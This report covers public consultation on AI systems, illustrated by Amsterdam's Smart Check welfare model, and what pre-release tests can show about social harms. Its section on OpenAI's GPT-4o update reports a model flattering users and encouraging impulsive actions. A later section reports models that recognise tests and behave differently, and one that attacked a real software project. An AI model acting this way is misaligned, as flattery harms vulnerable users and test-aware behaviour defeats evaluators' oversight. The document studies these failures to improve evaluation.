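The Code also requires a company to describe whether outside input, including from governments, influences its decisions to go ahead with a model. A company that ignores such input can comply by saying so. The chapter's chairs assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The drafters consulted much more widely than the Code requires. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants and 40 workshops.

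For a benefits tool, an ordinary welfare law can be stronger than any of these documents. Article 47 of the Dutch Participation Act requires each municipality to set out how it will involve benefits clients. Clients must be able to advise on policy early, whether or not the municipality has asked, and to put items on the agenda of regular meetings with officials. The municipality must give them the information and support they need, but it does not have to follow their advice.

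### Whom to ask, and when

The benefits office could consult claimants, their families, caseworkers, landlords, advice charities and academics, but it would probably hear most from people who already enjoy giving their opinion. Amsterdam has a panel of residents who signed up for surveys, and they reply at a high rate because they are interested. To reach others, a partner organisation, Digital Rights House, talked to residents in parks and community centres about the city's algorithms in May 2023, but it reached only a handful.

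People who never applied for benefits are even harder to find, though the tool might be keeping them away. The office could ask food banks or doctors to put it in touch with them.

Cities have also set up standing councils. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad (algorithm advisory council) consists of academic experts, while Amsterdam's Participation Council had up to 15 members, drawn from benefits recipients and interest groups. The academics are better placed to find a flaw in the code, but Amsterdam's members can better describe how an investigation affects a family.

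People can change more when they are consulted earlier. Claimants could persuade the benefits office to send text messages instead of buying software if it consults them before signing a contract, but a month before launch they could perhaps only improve the wording of a letter. At a US workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University recommended involving people who know the field before development starts, while a team is still deciding what would count as success. He observed that even projects that include frontline workers and community members rarely let them help design the measures.

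People consulted early find it hard to comment on a system that does not exist yet, so the office would need to consult them again when it has a prototype, and once more after the first months of use.

### Choosing a method

openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* compares methods that the city has tried. The table covers four of them, and adds two that researchers and companies use.

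| Method | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Personal experience in depth, including from people who would never attend a meeting | Hard to do with many people |
| Survey | Quick answers from a large number of people | Little depth, and often little influence |
| Citizen panel | A small group that learns how a system works and follows it for months | Takes a lot of time and leaves out the wider public |
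| Co-design | Fitting a product to the people who will use it | Tends to assume that the product should exist |
| Scenario writing | Harms with no metric, and the steps that lead to them | Says little about how likely a harm is |
| Expert panel | Technical and legal flaws, and lessons from similar systems | Experts seldom bear the harm |

In scenario writing, participants write a short story about life with the system, and researchers sort the stories by the harms they contain. Experts on a panel can also give probabilities, in a more formal exercise with its own rules.

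The methods work better together. In August 2023, Amsterdam surveyed residents about the images its camera cars record in the street. The results guided the developers and helped the city set up a citizen panel, which worked with the developers throughout the project.

### Power over the outcome, and a record of dissent

Before anyone attends a meeting, the organisation should decide what the participants can change. It might only inform them, or it might take their advice, promise a written answer to each objection, or give them a vote or a veto. Amsterdam's rules for participation require officials to be clear about this from the start. People are angrier when they discover at the end that the decision was never open.

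A summary of a consultation can easily leave out objections. Suppose 12 claimants review the ranking tool, and nine of them accept it. The three who object all hold several short-term jobs, and the tool ranks people in that group too high. A report that "most participants supported the tool" would be accurate but would omit the most important objection. A better record would quote each objection and state who raised it, how the office replied and who made the final decision.

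Even a clear objection may have no effect if nobody can measure the harm. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the National Academies workshop about a New York City law that requires companies to audit automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. When advocates asked why it did not cover disability, she said, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Givens suggested advisory councils drawn from affected groups.

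### Do wider groups find harms that developers miss?

The most direct evidence comes from *End-User Audits* (2022) by Michelle Lam and colleagues. They asked 17 people without technical training to examine a widely used model that scores online comments for toxicity. Each participant rated a few comments. A tool then predicted how that person would rate thousands more and showed where the model's scores differed from those predictions. Participants rediscovered problems that formal audits had found. They also raised problems that had received little attention, such as the model's tendency to miss veiled hate and to flag slurs that minority groups use about themselves.

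Two studies asked people what harms they expected from technology that was still taking shape. In *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), Kimon Kieslich and colleagues had 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators write scenarios about generative AI in the news, and the groups differed in the harms they expected. In *Particip-AI* (2024), Jimin Mun and colleagues surveyed 295 people in the United States about future uses of AI. The harms respondents described, including a loss of trust in institutions, complemented the lists experts had drawn up.

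These results support consultation as a way to lengthen the list of possible harms, but they are weaker evidence that the longer list is more accurate. None of the studies tracked which harms later occurred, and a group that imagines freely will also name some that never do. Lam's findings are the easiest to check because participants were looking at a real model's output, but there were only 17 participants. A stronger study would give developers and outsiders the same system and equal time, then follow the system for years to count how many of the harms that appeared each group had predicted.

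### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried both consultation and testing on Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each application and send the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing software to send fewer people to the investigators and find more of the real errors. The city expected the software to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

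The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and was a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

#### The clients' council objects

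City staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council in autumn 2021. "We distrusted it from the start," recalled Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop.

According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory and that the city was processing too much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications. It was also worried that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%, which means the software would process the data of about 970 honest applicants for every 30 fraudulent ones.

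That argument is strong but incomplete, because caseworkers already read every application. Whether the software was disproportionate depended partly on whether it would reduce needless investigations, which nobody knew yet. The developers removed age and some other variables and continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said the full council would never have supported the idea and there was "too much emotion in that group".

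#### The bias tests

In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the city's analysts ran the model on recent applications. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports this first version's results under several definitions of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
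|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests the opposite, because the model was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch person. The city chose the second row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was reasonable, but it was also a judgement about whose burden counts. Officials made that judgement, whereas Holstein wants affected people to share in such decisions.

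By that standard, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged more men than women. The analysts found the opposite pattern in the caseworkers' own decisions, with more mistakes about women and Dutch nationals.

The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had deserved an investigation, they gave those with a Western nationality more weight and those with a non-Western nationality less. Among the other applicants, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between nationality and errors, and the gap almost vanished. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the correction made the model less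 fair to parents.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned in a letter that a model could pass a test for bias against migrants as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women, or against those in certain postcodes. He thought the project was a bad idea however carefully the city tested it.

#### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Accounts differ on the exact dates, but the pilot had ended by September. The city council learned of it only in March, when the project was already several years old. If the model flagged an application, an employee first checked whether it deserved an investigation, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry.

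The Pulitzer Center article reports that the model flagged more people for investigation than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The journalists also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a bias the city had not checked for.

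Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags mainly to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed the excess flagging, but the new bias was harder to explain.

The city's own summary, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable to the model. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more convincing on performance, because they obtained detailed results from the city and published their method. On bias, the two accounts may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%,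 or about 146 women compared with 120 men. Even if the model treated the sexes equally, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot out of 13. The city could reasonably call such a result inconclusive, but the result would not show that the model was fair.

The team wanted another 12 months of testing, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The project had cost around €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, although the city had analyzed their decisions and found them biased.

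### What the council caught and what the tests caught

The council questioned whether the city should be scoring welfare applicants at all. Its members would have preferred the city to deal with rising living costs, constant demands for paperwork and officials' distrust of clients. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. These objections concern the system's purpose, so no bias test could resolve them, even by showing that the model was perfectly fair. The council also objected to the use of age before the analysts had measured its effect.

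Testing uncovered facts that the council could not have known. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the existing process discriminatory, but the analysts showed which groups the caseworkers treated worse, and these were not the groups that the software's critics had worried about most. Only a live trial revealed that the corrected model had become biased against women and Dutch applicants, which nobody appears to have predicted.

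The council's opposition looks wise in hindsight, but its members were right partly for reasons unrelated to the pilot's results. Their objection to profiling would have been just as strong if the model had flagged fewer people and shown no bias, though the city would then probably have kept the software.

### Token participation

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which companies involve people to make a product look legitimate. They pointed out that much participation in AI is unpaid or unrecognised work, such as labelling images. Consultation can also be brief and entirely on the designers' terms. They argued for long-term relationships in which participants hold real power.

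Fernando Delgado and colleagues criticised projects that add "diverse stakeholders" without deciding what those people can change. For a later paper, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), they reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. Most projects asked people for their preferences on limited matters, and few let them help decide what to build or whether to build it.

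Some of this criticism applies to Smart Check. The Participation Council first saw the plan about two years after design began. Its advice changed the variables but did not stop the pilot, and the alderman ended the project after the bias results. The public register entry, last updated in September 2025, is also one-sided. It lists the impact assessments and still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications, but omits the council's objection and the pilot's results.

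In January 2024, two months after the alderman's decision, the city abolished the council. According to the municipality's official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the council was not working properly. The notice does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the dispute was the cause. For about a year, the city consulted client organisations without a formal council.

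Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) then set up a new council. The city executive appoints its 6 to 12 members, who cannot have served on the old council. When the executive asks for advice, the council has six weeks to reply and can extend this once by up to four weeks. The executive must expressly weigh advice that arrives on time but may ignore late advice. City staff must also explain policy questions and help with the writing, which could make the council more effective or more dependent on the people it advises.

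Critics often propose binding powers as a remedy, and there are a few working examples. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh food charity whose donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities. The system then combined the models' votes on where each donation should go. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how patients, surgeons and others argued for about ten years over the formula that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. An early proposal would have maximised years of life gained at the expense of older patients, and the final version was a compromise.

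Giving the Participation Council a veto would have spared nearly 1,600 applicants from the pilot, but it would also have ended the project in March 2022, and the city might never have measured its caseworkers' bias. The council's 15 members also may not have represented all of Amsterdam's welfare recipients, who numbered around 35,000 and some of whom might have welcomed fewer home visits.

A narrower power would avoid some of these problems. The council could have helped choose the definition of fairness and set how large a gap would stop the pilot. The city could also have agreed to publish a written answer to every objection before the pilot began. Neither step would have satisfied members who rejected profiling altogether, but the second would have required the alderman to answer them in public.

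Payment is easier to arrange. Members of Amsterdam's old council received a monthly allowance, and members of the new one can claim expenses up to the tax-free limit for volunteers, about €2,100 a year in 2025. That is little for work that experts would bill by the hour. But if the city paid welfare recipients much more, the money could count as income and reduce their benefits. A city that wants to pay them properly may need to change its own benefit rules first.

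## What tests before release can show about social effects

Amsterdam's analysts tested their welfare model on past applications, but only a live pilot showed how it would treat new ones. Chatbot developers have the same problem on a much larger scale. Before a release, they can test a model on thousands of questions overnight and watch a few hundred volunteers use it, but they cannot observe what happens when millions of people make it part of their daily lives.

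A pre-deployment test is any evaluation of an AI system before the public or a customer uses it. These tests range from automated quizzes to month-long trials, and they detect some kinds of harm much more easily than others.

### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety tests into three layers. Capability tests cover the system itself, including its answers, training data and filters. Human interaction tests cover the people who use it, for example whether they rely on it too much. Systemic impact tests cover the society, economy and natural environment around it. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, drew on safety engineering for this wider view.

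Tests of a model's capabilities can measure some aspects of misinformation. A tester can ask the model factual questions and check the answers against Wikipedia or a list of known myths. One such test, TruthfulQA, looks for false beliefs that models pick up from human writing. But a false output is not always harmful. A video of a cat scuba diving is unlikely to fool anyone, while a genuine photograph with the wrong caption can mislead many people. Fact-checking also works badly when experts have not yet reached agreement, as happened early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

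At the human interaction layer, researchers show people a model's output and measure what they believe afterwards. In several experiments that Weidinger and colleagues reviewed, AI-written misinformation deceived people more easily than misinformation written by humans. Such experiments can also reveal a safeguard's side effects. For example, labelling some items as fake can make people more inclined to believe unlabelled ones. A company can run these studies before release, but the volunteers will be reading material from researchers rather than a message from someone they trust.

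At the systemic layer, evaluators look at whether people lose trust in the news or false material crowds out good information. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that developers can anticipate these harms but can measure them only after release, because the harms take time and widespread use to appear. A small pilot may even mislead. A local paper may close if everyone in a town of 50,000 gets their news from a chatbot, but a pilot with 500 residents will hardly affect it.

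| Layer | Question about misinformation | What developers can do before release | What they can learn only later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does the model produce false statements? | Ask factual questions and check a sample of answers | How it handles events that have not happened yet |
| Human interaction | Do people believe the statements? | Run experiments with volunteers | What people believe after months of everyday use |
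| Systemic impact | Does public information or trust get worse? | Make forecasts, study older technologies, run small pilots | The size of the effect, and whether it happens at all |

When the researchers collected the existing tests of generative AI in October 2023, most were at the capability layer, and three quarters covered only text. This is probably partly because a quiz costs little to repeat for every new model, while an experiment needs new volunteers each time.

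### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test at the right layer can still measure the wrong thing, which is the problem of construct validity. Social scientists have long worried about this problem because nobody can observe intelligence or social class directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied social scientists' methods to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness*.

American hospitals, for example, offer extra help to patients with complex needs. Software chose the patients by predicting who would cost the most, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less in the past than equally ill white patients. The software could therefore have predicted costs perfectly and still chosen the wrong people. In one model that researchers studied, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

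Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity. Take a company that measures how much misinformation its chatbot produces by asking it 500 questions about common myths. It could check the following:

- Face validity: do the scores look plausible to people who know the subject?
- Content validity: do the questions cover everything the company means by misinformation, including half-truths and false news?
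- Convergent validity: do models that score well also score well on other sound tests of misinformation?
- Discriminant validity: do the scores differ from those on tests of something else, such as general knowledge?
- Predictive validity: do the scores predict anything outside the test, such as how many errors fact-checkers find in real conversations?
- Hypothesis validity: do the scores fit what researchers have good reason to expect, for example that models do worse on topics where false claims are common online?
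- Consequential validity: what happens once people rely on the score? Developers might simply train the model on the 500 myths.

According to *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Ren and colleagues showed in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, rise with a model's general ability. This is a problem of discriminant validity, because the scores don't clearly separate safety from ability. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety.

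Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest a way to build better tests, using text that demeans social groups as an example. They start with the background concept, which includes everything people might mean by demeaning text. They then narrow it to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that names the groups and the patterns to look for, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease. Measurement instruments, such as instructions for the people who will count those patterns, then produce the measurements. An earlier version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), observes that AI researchers tend to skip the systematized concept and go straight from a broad idea to an instrument.

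The people affected can contribute most at the second level. A welfare claimant may not be able to judge a classifier, but she can easily tell its designers that their definition leaves out the insults she hears most. She can do this only if the designers have written the definition down.

#### A bias test that mostly tracks reasoning

BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. It gives a model short passages about people from different groups and asks a question about each. In one typical item, a young woman and an old man are waiting at a bank's help desk, and the question is who has trouble with the bank's app. The passage does not contain the answer, so the right response is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the old man is wrong. Other passages do contain the answer. BBQ-accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right.

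*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. The ranking from BBQ-accuracy resembled those from reasoning tests more than those from other bias tests. This makes sense because a model with better reading comprehension will get more of the answers right, whatever stereotypes it has learned. The finding matters because BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

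The result does not prove that BBQ is a bad test. Rankings from different safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly, even when the benchmarks were said to measure the same thing, and Desai and colleagues point out that two tests can disagree because they define a concept in different but reasonable ways. Still, a company's report of a better BBQ-accuracy score is little evidence that its model treats people more fairly.

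#### One set of answers, five verdicts

The choice of scoring system can change the result of a safety test. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave 13 open models the questions from five safety benchmarks, whose categories of harm all come from AI companies' usage policies. They then scored each set of answers with all five benchmarks' scoring systems. On one set of questions, the systems classified 97%, 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the answers as unsafe. The strictest system counted almost any reply as unsafe, while the most lenient counted a reply as unsafe only if it contained specific harmful details.

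The benchmarks ranked the models in similar ways on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning and hate, where the harm depends more on context. This suggests that safety benchmarks are least dependable for some of the harms that matter most to society. The result is early, since it covers only 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call that part of their analysis exploratory.

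### How many people a test needs

Some harms are easy to define but rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, the chance that a random group of *n* users includes none of them is 0.9993 to the power *n*. That chance falls to 5% when

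*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9993) ≈ 4,300.

A developer therefore needs about 4,300 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. These users would also have to resemble the public, and a company's own staff do not.

One case reveals nothing about whether a new version makes things worse. To find that out, the developer could give the old version to one group and the new version to another, an arrangement known as an A/B test, and compare the rates. Say the true rate rises from 0.07% to 0.08%. By the usual standards, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of people in each group is then roughly

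*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. With these rates, the answer is about 1.2 million people in each group.

That rise is tiny as a percentage, but ChatGPT has a very large number of users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and the company reported 1.2 billion by September. At that size, an increase of 0.01 percentage points is 120,000 more people every week.

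| Rate rises from 0.07% to | People needed in each group | Extra people affected each week among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 1.2 million | 120,000 |
| 0.105% | 112,000 | 420,000 |
| 0.14% | 34,000 | 840,000 |

The formula for sample size divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting a small change takes far more people. A company that compared 50,000 people using the new version with 50,000 others would probably notice if the rate doubled, but would have less than one chance in ten of detecting the rise to 0.08%.

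These figures are optimistic because they assume the developer can recognise every case. OpenAI relies on automated detection and warns that, when a condition is this rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, a detector that finds 90% of real cases and wrongly flags one healthy user in a thousand would flag about 630 real cases and 1,000 false ones among a million users. The false alarms would make the change harder to detect, and the developer would need about 3.2 million people in each group instead of 1.2 million.

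The 0.07% figure also does not measure how many people ChatGPT has made ill. Some of the people it includes would have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT, and some may have turned to it because they were already unwell.

Difficult conversations are rare, but developers can write their own to test a model. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations and judged that an updated GPT-5 responded as intended in 92% of them, up from 27% for the previous version. The company could measure this large improvement without relying on conversations with users in distress. But OpenAI chose the conversations to be hard, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. Clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The test also cannot show whether months of conversation with a model helped cause a person's trouble, because it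 covers only how the model treats someone already in trouble.

### How OpenAI released a sycophantic chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. Its own tests had mostly favoured the update. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how it trained and tested the update.

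Developers train such models partly by rewarding the responses that score best on various measures. This time OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. In describing the testing, they report that staff called the chosen version HH.

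| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, and answers on topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test | What a small share of real users preferred and how they used it | Users liked it and were more likely to return each day |
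| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Whether the model flatters users or agrees with them too readily | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and chose to release the update, which reached all users by Friday 25 April. People soon complained of absurd flattery. When one user jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

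The two accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew beforehand. The company wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never entered the formal results. If so, the company lacked a process that gave enough weight to the information it already had.

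The A/B test failed because it measured whether people liked the update, while OpenAI wanted to know whether the update was good for them. Flattery makes people like an update more but can be bad for them, so the scores rose as the problem got worse. Testing on more people would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

Sycophancy is not especially hard to measure. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, and OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their tests were not yet part of the release process.

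The rollback did not entirely solve the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it dated from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many crises flattery caused, and HH was available for only a few days, but they do show why the effect on users deserved more attention than whether they came back the next day.

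OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also promised to block a release over behaviour problems even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or testers' judgement.

### A trial of chatbots and loneliness

Researchers can run a randomised trial to find out how a chatbot affects people over several weeks. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did so before the sycophantic update, using an earlier version of GPT-4o. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

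The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. Three conditions used text, three used a neutral voice and three used a more expressive voice. Within each format, people talked about whatever they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal one such as history and technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use.

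After accounting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. The differences were small (0.03 to 0.04 points for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4), and they faded among people who talked for longer. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones, which makes it hard to combine the two measures into a single score for emotional harm.

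The finding that received the most attention was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and showed more dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the study was not randomised. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or people who are having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more. A trial that randomly asked some participants to limit their time could help distinguish between these explanations.

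The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The researchers first measured dependence after people had used the chatbot for a week, so they could have missed an early effect.

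A trial of this size would also reveal little about the rarest harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a group of 981 users has about an even chance of including nobody with those signs that week.

Randomisation still helped, because usage data alone might have led a developer to conclude that voice makes conversations more emotional. In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that most signs of emotional content were 3 to 10 times as common in ordinary voice conversations with ChatGPT as in text ones. In the trial, where people could not choose between voice and text, the text conversations were more emotional. The studies counted these signs in slightly different ways, but a likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation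 tend to choose voice.

A company could run such a trial before releasing a major feature, but running one before every update would be much harder. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and a 28-day trial, including recruitment and analysis, could easily last until the next update.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods rely on a system behaving after release as it did in testing, but a model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. In some scenarios, the model then misbehaved more often.

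Evidence from 2026 suggests that models are recognising tests more often. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. The attack rate did not fall when the institute told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, so recognising the test does not fully explain such behaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, also reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

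Those tests covered security and misconduct, and they do not show that models flatter people less when tested. But tests of social harm could easily have the same weakness, because a scripted user who explains his despair in three tidy paragraphs does not write much like a frightened person. Testers can reduce the problem by using real conversations, with permission, and by checking after release whether the model behaves the same way with the public.

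### The argument for testing in real use

Some researchers conclude that developers need a different kind of test. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's immediate outputs (first-order effects) from the longer-term results of using it (second-order effects). Benchmarks are designed to measure first-order effects. Most put a single question to a model and score its answer, so they cannot show how people interpret that answer or what they do next.

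A benchmark could show that an AI reading tutor for schools explains poems correctly 95% of the time. It would not show whether pupils will paste the explanations into their homework, or whether teachers will stop setting poems because they can no longer tell who has read them.

Schwartz and colleagues would begin by asking teachers, pupils and parents what the tutor should change and how anyone could tell whether it had. The evaluators would then define ideas such as "understanding a poem" precisely enough to look for them. Next they would combine red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail, with field testing, in which people use it normally. Red teaming might uncover a way to make the tutor write the whole essay, and a field test would show how many pupils do that.

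This account of what benchmarks leave out is convincing, but field tests have drawbacks too. They expose people to a product that may harm them, so participants need to know about the risk and be able to leave. They are slow, and a result from one school may not apply to another. A field test in ten classrooms also cannot show what happens to exams once every pupil in the country has an AI tutor, which researchers can study only after release.

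### Why developers should still test before release

Despite these limits, the GPT-4o episode is a good argument against releasing a model early and learning from the public. A test for sycophancy could have cost very little. If the old model agreed with a user's false claim 10% of the time and the new one 20%, about 200 test conversations with each version would be enough to detect the change, by the same formula and standards as before. Detecting the small rise in psychosis or mania would take 2.4 million people. A behaviour that may lead to harm is often far more common than the harm itself, so developers can look for the behaviour first.

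Tests before release also catch many ordinary faults, such as wrong drug doses, leaked phone numbers and instructions for making weapons. Developers can repeat the tests on every version and compare the results without anyone getting hurt. Faults are also easier to fix before people depend on the product. Weidinger and colleagues warn that evidence gathered after release may come too late to prevent harm, or to undo a society's reliance on a harmful technology.

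Critics reasonably worry that good scores will reassure people too much, because customers may assume that someone has checked the product's effects on society. If a company stopped testing, it would remove that false reassurance but also lose the warnings that tests provide. The company could instead keep testing and publish what each test measured, how many people or conversations it included and which harms it could not have detected.

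Developers usually learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. If a chatbot agrees with a scripted user that his neighbours are stealing his thoughts, the developer has found a fault that needs fixing, even though the conversation was artificial. If the chatbot responds well, the developer knows only that it handled that conversation once, with a scripted user.

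## Choosing and recording the harms that have no metric

After testing, a developer has results for only some of the harms it is worried about. For example, a hypothetical company is about to release a chatbot that secondary-school pupils will use for homework and for advice about their friends. Staff have measured how often it gives wrong medical advice, reveals personal data or agrees with a false claim. They also suspect that pupils who take every quarrel to a chatbot will get less practice at settling quarrels themselves, but there is no accepted test for this.

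The company could leave the quarrels off its list of risks because it can't measure them, or it could list them as unmeasured. OpenAI's framework for severe risks mostly leaves out harms that can't be measured, while NIST wants organisations to list them.

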